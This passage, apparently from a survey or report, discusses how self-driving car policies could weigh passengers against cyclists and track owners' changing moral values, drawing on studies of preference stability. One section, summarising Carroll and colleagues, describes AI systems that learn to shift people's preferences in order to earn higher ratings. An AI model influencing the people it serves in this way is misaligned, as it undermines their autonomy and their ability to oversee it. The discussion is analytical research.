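Safety training and camera input also create practical obstacles. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* reports that models often refused at first to answer its dilemmas because of their built-in safety training, but a driving policy must produce some action even when a crash is imminent. It must also work from camera images instead of a written description. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found, using dilemmas not limited to driving, that images could distract models from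 moral considerations and lead them to give answers that training on text had not prevented.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a language model drive a simulated car, guided by examples based on Confucian principles. It finished 72% to 93% of its highway runs without a collision. These figures measure how safely the model drove, but not how it would divide risk between its passengers and a cyclist.

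### What driving records leave out

Developers have too few examples to learn from, whichever method they use. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched 6,391,012 miles of Waymo's driving logs for rare and difficult situations, such as furniture on the road or a cyclist behaving unexpectedly. Their software picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of these, or 0.03% of the total.

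Even these are mostly not collision choices. At Samuel Schwartz's supposed rate of one per 12 billion miles, logs of this size would have about a 1 in 1,900 chance of containing one. A policy therefore has to extrapolate from other situations when it faces a collision choice. Two policies could handle every recorded mile identically and still hit different people in an emergency, and the records would give no basis for choosing between them.

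Developers can invent the missing cases, as Mbrice and colleagues did, but someone must then decide what the car should do in each one. Expert ratings help in less extreme situations. Xu and colleagues had experts rate three possible paths in each scenario from 0 to 10, and made sure that at least one path scored above 6. This method suits situations with at least one good option, which a choice between collisions lacks. The shortage of cases matters much less for everyday risk sharing, since the logs contain many examples of cars passing cyclists.

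Everyday records have a different weakness, because a driver's behaviour does not reveal the driver's values. Somebody who passes close to a cyclist may care little about cyclists, or may have failed to notice this one, misjudged the gap or been unable to steer more precisely. In the earlier example with a truck and a cyclist, a collision would harm the cyclist four times as much as the driver. A driver who stays exactly midway between the truck and the cyclist may count their own safety four times as much as the cyclist's, or may count both equally but wrongly think that both would be hurt equally badly. No amount of footage from that situation could distinguish these two drivers. A car with accurate harm estimates would keep to the middle if it adopted the first driver's values, but move 25 cm towards the truck if it adopted the second's.

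The problem is worst in emergencies, when people have the least control. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025), a paper on skidding cars, describes ideal demonstrations as nearly impossible to collect because human drivers struggle to react properly. A program that treated every action as a deliberate choice would infer that more than a third of the drivers in the two-second virtual-reality experiment preferred hitting five pedestrians to taking an empty path.

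Comparisons avoid part of this problem, because a rater has time to think and does not need to steer well. But a rater can still overlook something in a two-second clip, and the choice alone does not show the rater's reason. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore has raters record their reasons along with their choices, and trains the reward model to predict both. If a rater prefers the wider pass and gives smoothness as the reason, developers at least know not to count that answer as concern for the cyclist.

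## Do people's values about these trade-offs change?

A reward model built from people's comparisons is useful only if those people would still choose the same way later. Suppose a car owner watches the same two clips in January and in June. In January she prefers the wide pass, which is safer for the cyclist. In June she prefers the close pass, which is safer for the people in the car. At least four things could explain this:

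- Her circumstances were different. In June her daughter was in the back seat, and she has always accepted extra risk for herself but not for her daughter.
- Her values have changed for good. She now thinks a car should put its occupants first, and she will still think so next year.
- Her answers vary at random. She finds the two passes about equally good and might pick either on any given day.
- The car has changed her. It has passed cyclists closely for months, and she no longer notices how close it comes.

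If the owner answered differently because the daughter was in the car, her rule is the same as before, and the car only needs to detect who is on board. If her values have changed, the car is out of date. If she answered at random, updating the car to match would make it worse. And if the car's own driving changed her values, following her new answer would justify how it drives in future by a preference it had produced.

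Her two answers fit all four explanations, but asking her more questions could help tell them apart. If she picks the wide pass again when she is alone, her daughter's presence probably explains the change. If she switches back and forth within a week, her answers are probably random. Detecting the car's influence is harder, because researchers would have to compare her with similar owners whose cars give cyclists more room.

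### The same question, asked again

Most evidence on how stable people's moral judgments are comes from studies that aren't about driving. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which someone could save five people by causing one person's death. About a week later they repeated the dilemmas, changing the characters' names so that fewer people would recognise the scenarios. Depending on the dilemma, 8% to 20% of people switched from one side of the scale to the other, with an average of 14%. On all six dilemmas, 46% of people stayed on the same side.

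Few of the switches seem to have come from reflection. When 241 of the participants returned for a third round, those who had switched before were more likely than the others to switch again. People who said they had changed their minds after thinking or talking about the dilemmas accounted for only about a fifth of the switches.

A little randomness is enough to produce such figures. If someone gives their less usual answer with probability p, two of their answers will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 14% when p is about 7.6%.

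Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks and made 60 such choices in each, including six that were repeated in every session. In one of these six, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. The answers split 53% to 47%.

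On controversial choices like this one, people departed from their usual answer about 10% to 14% of the time, according to the detailed results (the abstract says 10% to 18%). On uncontroversial choices in the larger of the two studies, they gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. Both studies were small, with 19 and 52 people. The percentages can't be compared directly with Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's because they measure something different. Someone who departs from their usual answer 13% of the time will give different answers on two occasions about 23% of the time.

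Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the variation, because people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. They varied most when the two patients were nearly equal by their own standards, as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Under this formula, a person whose scores for two patients always differ by 1.8 will choose the lower-scoring patient about 14% of the time without any change in values.

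Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible choices, not much more than the 73% for models of two different people. When the researchers simulated a person who always followed one fixed rule, two models of that simulated person agreed on only about 89% of choices. More than half of the disagreement between sessions could therefore arise even if people had settled values and applied them perfectly consistently, because 60 choices are too few to pin down a person's rule.

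In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of random variation in people's answers. With "response noise", a person's values stay fixed but their answers vary when the options are nearly tied. With "preference noise", the values themselves vary from one answer to the next. In their simulations, software that chose each question based on earlier answers learned faster despite response noise, but with preference noise it did so only when the variation was small. When a simulated person had many relevant values and these changed drastically, questions chosen this way did no better than random ones, and sometimes did worse.

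The largest of the kidney studies, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, November 2025), analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. On average, people changed their answers to repeated choices 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Models fitted to sessions further apart agreed slightly less, which is a weak sign that the way people decided drifted.

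The researchers then trained software to predict the participants' choices. When the software learned from each person's own answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for stable people. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's answers together. Some of the extra error is unavoidable, because if a person gives their less usual answer 14% of the time, even a perfect model of their values will be wrong 14% of the time. But for the most unstable people, predictions also got worse over time in three of four tests. Constant randomness would not cause that, so something about how these people chose was probably changing.

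None of these studies measured how much room people think a car should leave a cyclist. Those views might well be less stable than the kidney figures suggest, because many people would barely prefer one passing distance to another that differs by 20 centimetres. The studies also lasted only weeks, so they cannot show whether people's values drift over the ten years or more that someone might keep a car.

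### Passengers, pedestrians and parents

Studies of driving dilemmas show that the same person might answer differently as a passenger and as a pedestrian. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) asked 1,390 people in four experiments to imagine being a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Those who imagined being a passenger were the least willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those who imagined being a pedestrian were the most willing.

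Whether people took the passenger's or the pedestrian's role mattered less to their final verdict when one option saved many more lives. Most people in the passenger's role would have the car kill them to save two or more pedestrians. In one experiment, most people in the pedestrian's role would also die to save several passengers. Another experiment found no sign that people had said this just to look unselfish.

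Each participant took only one role, but Mayer and colleagues assigned the roles at random, so the roles very probably caused the difference. Someone who walks to work and takes a robotaxi home could therefore give two answers in a day without changing their values. It is less clear that either answer expresses a moral value. A person who thinks passengers deserve more protection, but thinks so only while riding, may simply want to live, which is understandable but is little evidence of what is fair.

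People's choices also depend on how long they have to decide. In the first one-against-one study in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, 21.5% of people given five seconds sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of those given 30 seconds. This gap was larger than the one between people in the passenger's role (32.4%) and those in the pedestrian's (22.8%). A car that followed the common advice to trust considered judgements over hasty ones would therefore protect pedestrians less in this case.

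In the same research, people's willingness to sacrifice the pedestrian did not differ significantly between cars whose second passenger was a child and cars whose second passenger was an adult. Parents of young children answered much like everyone else. But the child was only a figure in a drawing, and imagining a relative in the car did make a small difference in the 2015 surveys. A parent might therefore plausibly give passengers more weight when a daughter is in the car, but these experiments do not show how common such parents are.

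Research that follows the same people for years gives a better picture of how attitudes change when people become parents, though it concerns risk in general. Görlitz and Tamm (2015), in *Parenthood and Risk Preferences*, used a German survey in which people rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Of these people, 1,243 had a first child during the study. Women's ratings were about 0.6 points lower in the year after the birth, and men's were about 0.4 points lower. The decline began about two years before the birth and faded as the child grew up. It was no longer statistically detectable after about 12 years in women, and sooner in men.

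This pattern could reflect a change of values that later reverses, or a stable rule, such as taking fewer risks while a small child depends on you. A stable rule would be much easier for a car to handle, because the owner would only have to tell it the child's age.

However, people who become less willing to take risks do not necessarily want the car to give its passengers more weight. A new parent who wants the car to drive more slowly is putting safety ahead of time, which benefits cyclists as well as the baby. People may also feel more cautious without acting on it. A later version of the study, *Parenthood, risk attitudes and risky behavior* (Görlitz and Tamm, 2020), found that becoming a parent did not affect how much risk people took in their working lives.

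Parents report driving differently. In *Does the transition to parenthood influence driving?*, based on 16 interviews and a telephone survey of 165 parents, the main change they described was greater apprehension. But how parents actually drive is more complicated. Maasalo, Lehtonen and Summala's *Young females at risk while driving with a small child* examined women drivers in fatal American crashes from 1994 to 2013. The table compares those aged 25 to 39 who had an infant in the car with those who had no passengers.

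| Driver in a fatal crash | With an infant | Without passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding | 9.8% | 17.5% |
| Drunk | 5.5% | 20.9% |
| Asleep or fatigued | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| Inattentive or careless | 9.2% | 5.7% |

The figures compare different women, and only those who had a fatal crash, so they do not show how an individual changes when she puts a baby in the car. They fit the idea that mothers try harder to be safe but are more tired and distracted. Women under 25 who were alone with an infant were more likely to be at fault than women of the same age driving alone.

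Passengers can also affect how people drive. *Technology-Based Interventions, Assessments, and Solutions for Safe Driving Training for Adolescents* describes a study in which newly licensed teenagers had a higher crash risk when driving alone than with passengers. The researchers attributed this to social norms. If they are right, a self-driving car owner who rides alone might also choose a riskier setting than one who rides with friends.

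Age has a slower effect. innovations-report's *Risk-taking propensity changes, especially in young adulthood and in older age* describes an analysis of 44,076 Germans surveyed over ten years, which found that willingness to take risks changed most in those two periods. Like the research on parenthood, this mostly concerns how much risk people will take, not how they think a car should divide it.

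None of these studies followed people before and after a crash. Even if one had, a change in driving would not prove a change in values. A driver who slows down after a crash may care more about pedestrians, or may only have learned how long a car takes to stop.

### Which changes should a car follow?

Keswani and colleagues (2025) argue that software should follow "legitimate" changes, such as those that come from reflection, and ignore changes due to tiredness or wandering attention. These are hard to tell apart, even in their own data. About half of the 404 participants had fairly stable answers, and over the sessions these people tended to base their choices on fewer facts about the patients. We can't tell from the choices alone whether they were getting tired, which would make their earlier answers the better guide, or working out what mattered to them, which would favor the later ones.

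Asking people for their reasons would help, but not always. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, some people who said they had changed their minds had given the same ratings as before. Waiting to see whether a change lasts helps rule out randomness, but a lasting change can still be a bad one. For example, an owner might have a row with a cyclist and, for the next five years, want the car to give cyclists less room. That change lasts, and the owner can even give a reason for it.

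The way software presents questions can change people's answers. Landy, Lemli and colleagues, in *Moral preference reversals*, ran six studies with 719 people and found that two ways of asking which of two acts was more moral could produce opposite rankings. Boerstler and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which feedback affected people's judgements about kidney patients. If a carmaker rewrites the questions in its app and owners then answer differently, it should consider whether the new wording caused the change before it updates the cars.

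If the change is genuine, people may be unable to settle the matter in advance, for reasons the philosopher L. A. Paul gives in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Paul argues that some experiences teach people something they could not have known beforehand and also change what they care about. A leading example is having a child. People cannot choose parenthood simply by imagining how much they will value it, because they do not yet know what it is like and will judge it by different standards afterwards.

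If Paul is right, a childless buyer who decides in advance how the car should drive with a baby on board is partly guessing, which is a good reason to ask the buyer again after the birth. But the German survey suggests the guess need not be hopeless. Part of the fall in willingness to take risks came before the child was born, so that part cannot have depended on knowing what parenthood is like.

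Richard Pettigrew's 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves* offers a way for people to make decisions when their values change. Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like a group making a joint decision. Each self may value the possible outcomes differently, and the person chooses according to a weighted average of these values.

Suppose a car owner uses the method to pick one passenger weight for a fixed policy that will stay in her car for eight years. She wants 0.5 for the next two years and expects to want 0.6 for the following six, when she will have a child. If every year counts equally, the weight is the average, (2 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.6) / 8 = 0.575. If only her present self counts, it is 0.5. The method does not determine how much each self should count, and Pettigrew leaves people considerable freedom to decide this.

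If the car could be updated, she could choose 0.5 now and 0.6 later, with no need to compromise with her future self. But Pettigrew also gives past selves some influence. That could justify making the car slow to change a setting that its owner chose calmly but wants to override because she is late for work.

Both books mainly concern choices about a person's own life, whereas a passenger weight also affects other people, such as cyclists. An owner's sincere change of values gives a cyclist no reason to accept more risk. The new values should therefore count only within limits that are fair to the cyclist regardless of what the owner thinks.

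Within those limits, how sure should the car be before it follows a change? Suppose the owner slips and gives her less usual answer 14% of the time, and there is a 1% chance her values have reversed since the last check. One contrary answer raises that chance to about 6%. Three in a row raise it to about 70%, and four to about 93%, provided she gives them on separate occasions and her slips are independent. Four contrary answers from one tiring evening may be little more evidence than one.

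The car could reasonably act sooner on a change in its owner's values that protects third parties than on one that endangers them. If it wrongly concludes that she has become more generous, she bears the extra risk and can correct the setting, whereas if it wrongly concludes that she has become more selfish, the risk falls on people who may never learn of the mistake. This argument is weaker when her daughter is in the car, because the daughter would share her mother's extra risk without having answered any of the questions.

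A robotaxi company's yearly passenger survey might show growing support for protecting occupants even if nobody's values had changed. This could happen if the first passengers were mostly young enthusiasts and later ones included more parents. The company would have to question some of the same people each year to find out whether anyone had changed their mind. It would also have to ask the cyclists and pedestrians who share the streets with its cars, whose values may be changing in the opposite direction.

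## Can a fixed learned policy follow values that change?

A fixed policy, which nobody updates after installation, can follow some changes in what its owner wants but not others. If the car's inputs differ between two situations, and the policy's training covered both, it can act differently in them. If the inputs are the same, it will act the same way, even if the owner's values changed in between.

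A fixed policy can therefore apply a rule such as "keep further from trucks when a child is on board", as long as the car can detect the child and developers trained the policy on trips with and without children. But it cannot adopt a new rule just because the owner changes her mind.

### The same road, before and after a birth

In the ethical knob example from Contissa and colleagues, the passenger has a 0.5 chance of dying if the car swerves, and a third party has a 0.9 chance if it stays on course. The car should swerve if the weight given to the passenger's life is below about 0.64. Suppose developers train a policy on the choices of an owner who gives her own life a weight of 0.6. The policy swerves, as she would want. She then has a child and comes to think that a parent's life should count for more, even when she is driving alone. She now gives her life a weight of 0.7, so she would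 want the car to stay on course. But the car still swerves, because its sensors detect the same road and the same people as before.

If she wanted the higher weight only when her child was in the car, the car could detect whether the child was there. But a policy trained only on choices she made before the birth would have no examples with her child on board, so it might not act as she wished in that case.

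The outdated policy would still match the owner's new values most of the time. At a passenger weight of w, the car should swerve if the passenger's risk divided by the third party's risk is below (1 − w)/w. That limit is 0.67 for a weight of 0.6 and 0.43 for a weight of 0.7, so the old and new values lead to different choices only when the ratio falls between those limits. If each risk were equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, this would happen in about 12% of cases, so the owner could watch her car for years without noticing that its policy was outdated.

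Whether the birth of a child counts as a change in the owner's values or in her circumstances depends partly on what information the car has. If her profile recorded that she had a young child, a policy trained on data from many parents could use that fact. It would then weigh risks roughly as a typical parent does, which might not match how she weighs them.

### Preferences as an input

A conditioned policy takes a statement of preferences as an extra input. To build one for the example above, developers could train it on the same simulated emergency with many passenger weights, rewarding it for swerving at 0.6 and for staying on course at 0.7. The owner could then change the weight without retraining the policy. A fixed policy can follow a change of values if someone first expresses that change in its inputs.

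Two systems published in 2026 do this for driving style. *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy with one input for a driver's lasting habits and another for what the driver wants at the moment. Thirty people answered a questionnaire about their background and driving, then drove twenty scenarios in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The researchers trained one network to turn each questionnaire into a list of numbers, and another to do the same with recorded driving, so that the two lists from the same person were similar. The policy receives the list from the questionnaire, so it can try to imitate a driver it has no recordings of.

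The other input is an instruction such as "I'm late for work". A language model proposed how much the training should reward safety, efficiency and comfort for each kind of instruction, and experts reviewed its proposals.

Wang and colleagues trained the policy on 25 of the drivers and held back the other five. They sorted all the drivers into groups by their recorded driving and checked whether the policy's imitation of each driver fell into that driver's group. The imitation matched the group on 11 of 12 routes for each of two drivers from the training set, and on 10 of 12 for each of two held-back drivers. A rival system, which received weights for speed and comfort, matched the group on 3 to 7 of the 12. Ten evaluators compared the imitations with the drivers' own recordings and rated their similarity, on average, at 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10, against 3.5 to 6.2 for the rival.

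The instructions also changed how the car drove. With aggressive instructions, it averaged 7.7 metres per second and took 27 seconds per route, compared with 6.2 metres per second and 47 seconds with conservative ones. Its success rate was lower with aggressive instructions, at 67% compared with 72%. Another version used the same weights on safety, efficiency and comfort for every instruction, and its average speeds were almost identical, at 7.86 and 7.75 metres per second. Adding instructions as an input is therefore not enough unless training also rewards different behaviour for different instructions.

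In *STAGE*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a slider from −1 (conservative driving) to 1 (aggressive driving). They recorded people driving a simulator in deliberately varied styles and trained a network to score how aggressive each action was. They used the same kind of training formula as for a reward model, but labelled which of two actions was more aggressive with a hand-written rule instead of human judgements. The rule gave points for speed and heavy use of the throttle. If another vehicle was within 20 metres, it also gave points for being close to that vehicle and for moving away from the lane line. They then trained the driving policy to imitate the recordings, with the style score as an input.

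At low settings, the simulated car waited behind slower traffic, and at high settings it overtook. Over 20 randomly generated scenarios, it safely completed an average of 92.1% of the distance, compared with 78.6% for a system that offered three separate styles. Liu and colleagues report no passenger ratings. They used their own scoring network to measure how closely the car matched a person's style, so the result shows that the car responds to the slider, but not that people would judge its aggressiveness the same way. They also acknowledge that the same setting may seem aggressive on one road and cautious on another, so drivers might have to keep adjusting it.

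Both systems personalise driving style but not who bears lethal risk. The safety reward in *Drive My Way* depends on how soon a collision could happen, not on whom it would hurt. In *STAGE*, moving closer to any other vehicle counts as aggressive. A mother who wanted to protect her child would presumably choose a cautious setting, which would also make cyclists safer. But raising the weight given to passengers would protect the child partly by putting cyclists in more danger.

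Developers could add a passenger weight as another input. Liu and colleagues think their method could handle several style values, but say this would take much more data because training would have to cover combinations of them. A policy trained on weights from 0.3 to 0.7 might also behave unpredictably at 0.9. To check that the input works, a tester could replay the emergency above while raising the weight from 0 to 1. The car should stop swerving at about 0.64. If it kept swerving until 0.8, the setting would not have the effect the owner expected.

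An input can express only the preferences that developers planned for. If the owner comes to believe that people who cause a danger should bear more of the risk, she cannot tell the car this through a passenger weight. She could say it in ordinary language, but that is less precise. Liu and colleagues point out that "drive a bit faster" can have different effects in different models. Somebody also has to keep the input up to date. In *Drive My Way*, the numbers that represent a driver's habits stay the same until the driver answers the questionnaire differently.

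### A network that sets the knob

Another approach is to have the car choose the knob setting. In *A genetic approach to the ethical knob*, Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues (2020) ran simulations in which neural networks learned where to set it. The researchers sought a compromise between the passengers' ethical preferences and society's values.

*Lesson 5_Ethical_Knob*, a set of student notes on a lecture by Loreggia, one of the researchers, describes the method. The original knob expressed the passengers' attitude, whereas the new one shows the car's assessment of how much their lives should count in the current situation. This assessment depends on the number of pedestrians, how badly the car might hurt them, how badly a swerve might hurt the passengers, and which moral attitude the passenger has selected.

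The researchers used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection:

1. The simulation starts with a population of neural networks that behave randomly, each representing one car.
2. The cars face possible collisions, and each network earns rewards or penalties for its decisions.
3. The most successful networks become the parents of the next generation, and the process repeats.

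The car's rewards and penalties depend on what the average car would do. If the car turns when the average car would go straight, it earns a reward because it has done more than average to reduce the risk of losses. If it goes straight when the average car would turn, it receives a penalty.

Because the selected attitude is one of the inputs, a trained network could respond when a passenger selects a new one. But the network, not the passenger, determines how much difference the new attitude makes. It is harder to update the network when society's values change. The notes describe a reward based on the average behaviour of the community of cars, which may differ from what the public thinks is right. If public opinion changed after training, the researchers would have to change the reward and repeat the training.

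### Training the policy again

A company could also survey owners periodically and retrain their cars on the new answers. This can capture changes that no existing input could express, but only after a delay. If the company retrains once a year and people's values change at random times, each change will take six months on average to affect the car.

Owners would also have to keep answering questions about their moral preferences. Keswani and colleagues note that developers usually ask people about these only once. In their own kidney study, only 132 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed all five sessions, even though the study lasted no more than about two weeks and paid participants $12 an hour. If a carmaker questioned its customers every year for a decade, many would probably stop answering, and those who continued might not be typical.

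The company must then decide which answers to use. Keswani and colleagues ask whether software should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, their average or something else. In the example, the average of 0.6 and 0.7 is 0.65, just above the 0.64 threshold for the car to stay on course. Averaging therefore gives the new mother what she now wants in this emergency, but it would not if the average were below 0.64.

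Retraining can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change, so the company would need to repeat its safety tests. With a separate policy for each owner, a million owners would mean a million policies to test. A single policy conditioned on preferences is much easier to check, because testers can cover the whole permitted range before any owner uses it.

### Why feedback suits comfort better than collisions

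A system that acts for someone over a long time arguably needs continuing feedback. If a car drove a long journey with its sensors off, following steering commands calculated in advance, small errors in the predicted traffic, weather and grip would add up until it left the road. Sensors let the car correct these errors as they arise. People's values also change in ways that are hard to predict, so a system that serves someone for ten years needs fresh information about what that person wants. This information need not arrive every few seconds, but it has to arrive in time to be useful.

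The comparison is imperfect because a car's sensors measure its position on an existing road, whereas an owner may not yet know what she wants, and asking her may help form her opinion. The argument shows that a policy without feedback is likely to go out of date, but it does not show that every answer she gives is a reliable correction.

Feedback works well for comfort. A car brakes many times on each journey, and a passenger can say at once that it braked too sharply. The car can then brake more gently at the next red light. If it misunderstands the complaint, the passenger is only slightly uncomfortable and can complain again.

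Collision choices offer almost no such opportunities. If one arises every 12 billion miles, as Samuel Schwartz supposes, a car that travels 15,000 km a year would face one about every 1.3 million years. Even a fleet of a million such cars would face fewer than one a year. Any feedback would come after someone had been hurt, and the person with the most reason to object might have died.

Cars share risk between people often enough in everyday driving to get feedback on it, but that feedback comes mostly from people inside the car. In the earlier example with a truck and a cyclist, a car that counts the passenger and the cyclist equally drives 25 cm to the truck's side of the midpoint. Suppose passengers complain that the truck is frightening, and each complaint moves the car 5 cm away from it. After five complaints, the car drives at the midpoint, as it would if the passenger's weight had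 been raised from 0.5 to 0.8. The passengers may have only wanted a more relaxing ride, and the cyclist had no way to complain.

A company could prevent this by letting comfort feedback change how smoothly the car brakes, but not how much room it leaves a cyclist. For collision choices, it could ask owners about hypothetical cases. To detect a change from 0.6 to 0.7, it would need cases in which the passenger's risk is between 0.43 and 0.67 times the third party's, because both weights give the same answer in every other case. Owners would still be answering without having experienced the results of their choices.

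### Whose values should judge the car?

Even if a car always knew its owner's current values, its developers would have to decide which of her values, past, present or future, should be used to judge its driving. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied this problem mathematically. They started from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an action changes the state of the world and earns a reward. Their extension, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), has five parts:

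- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- Θ is the set of possible states of the person, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions the system can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken when the world is in state s and the person is in state θ, leads to the new states s′ and θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that a person in state θ would give for that action and its result.

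In the model, the system's actions can change the person as well as the world. In one of the paper's examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates this at −100 at first, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at +100. Over three steps, his ratings add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 if the system shows him conspiracy theories, and to 0 if it leaves him alone. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him, though he would have objected at the start.

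Something similar could happen in a car. Suppose an owner rates a wide pass of a cyclist at 0 and a close pass at −1. After three close passes she is used to them and rates each later one at +1 because it saves time. The table shows the total rating for 100 passes.

| Values used to judge the driving | 100 wide passes | 100 close passes |
|---|---|---|
| Her values at the time of each pass | 0 | 94 |
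| Her values at the start | 0 | −100 |
| Her values at the end | 0 | 100 |

If developers train the car to maximise her ratings at the time of each pass, the training will favour close passes, because these get higher ratings once they have changed her mind. This will happen even if nobody programs the car to manipulate her.

Judging the car by her starting values avoids this result but creates what Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in", in which the car keeps following those values even if she later changes her mind for good reasons. A fixed policy trained on her early choices does much the same, since it keeps applying the values in its training data. Following a person's starting values can also produce a result they dislike. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, so a system that follows this ambition pushes him into a life he then hates.

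Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which values count. The most cautious allows a system to act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as inaction. This would rule out the close passes, because the owner objected to them at the start, but in many cases it would leave inaction as the only option. They conclude that each of the eight either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

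A policy that takes the owner's values as an input can respond to her current values, but developers still have to decide which values to reward it for satisfying. Carroll and colleagues also warn that periodic retraining may not be enough. Once the owner is used to close passes, she may ask for them in every later survey.

### How far this applies to driving

A car's path planner usually looks only a few seconds ahead, so it cannot benefit from changing its owner's values over several months. Carroll and colleagues show that a short planning horizon removes only some incentives to influence people, because some kinds of influence are rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for instance, gets a click at once even if it later makes readers distrust the site. It is hard to think of an equally quick way for a car's steering to change someone's moral views.

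The risk is greater when a company chooses between versions of its software. If it keeps the version with the best customer ratings after a year, it may select one that has gradually made passengers comfortable with close passes. The company's choice would then reward effects that build up over a year, even though the planner itself doesn't look that far ahead. This is only a possibility, since Carroll and colleagues used small invented examples without data from real people. The risk also applies much more to everyday driving than to collision choices, which are too rare for anyone to get used to.

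The cautious rule is hard to apply to cars because a moving car cannot do nothing. Developers would have to compare the car's actions with some other baseline, such as the owner's own driving or the manufacturer's default setting. A close pass might be better than the owner's driving but worse than the default, so the choice of baseline could determine whether the rule allowed it.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that developers should aim to govern how AI systems influence people's preferences over time, not just satisfy their current preferences. They distinguish immediate wants from practical goals, longer-term commitments and abstract values. Under this distinction, an owner's immediate want to get to work on time could change her car's route that morning, but not how the car weighs its passengers' safety against other people's.

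Kanwal and Tran also want people's values to develop in ways that people themselves endorse on reflection and that are protected from manipulation. This is a sensible aim, but a carmaker would be a poor judge of whether its customers' values were developing well, since it profits when they are satisfied with its cars. Requiring the company to measure and limit its influence on those values would be safer than letting it guide them.

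### The cyclist's claim

Third parties have reason to object when a car follows its owner's new values, although the discussion so far has treated this as a success. In the emergency above, raising the weight from 0.6 to 0.7 cuts the passenger's chance of dying from 0.5 to 0 but raises the third party's from 0 to 0.9, so expected deaths rise from 0.5 to 0.9. The third party has done nothing to lose protection and may not even know that the owner has had a child. If every car followed its owner's values perfectly, a cyclist's safety would depend on events in the private lives of car owners they don't know.

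A manufacturer that let its cars follow the weight each owner places on passengers' safety would be deliberately creating differences in how much care cars take around cyclists. One could reply that cyclists already share the road with careful and careless drivers, but those differences are hard to prevent, and the law does not allow drivers to take less care because they have become parents.

The objection is much weaker when an owner travelling alone lowers her weight below 0.5, because she bears the extra risk herself. The EU appears to ban weights above 0.5 in emergencies, which would rule out 0.6 and 0.7 but perhaps not a weight below 0.5.

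Limits that protect third parties would have to cover driving style too. For one driver in the emergency-braking tests by Wang and colleagues, an aggressive instruction raised the car's average speed from 8.1 to 9.6 metres per second and cut the average gap to the vehicle ahead from 18.9 to 17.1 metres. The time gap therefore fell from about 2.3 to 1.8 seconds, which would endanger the people in that vehicle as well.

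A common limit would also need updates. Suppose a country lowers the highest permitted passenger weight from 0.5 to 0.4. Cars already sold with fixed policies would keep applying the old limit, just as the new mother's car kept swerving. If the cars had conditioned policies whose training covered the lower weight, the manufacturer could send them the new limit as an input that owners could not override.
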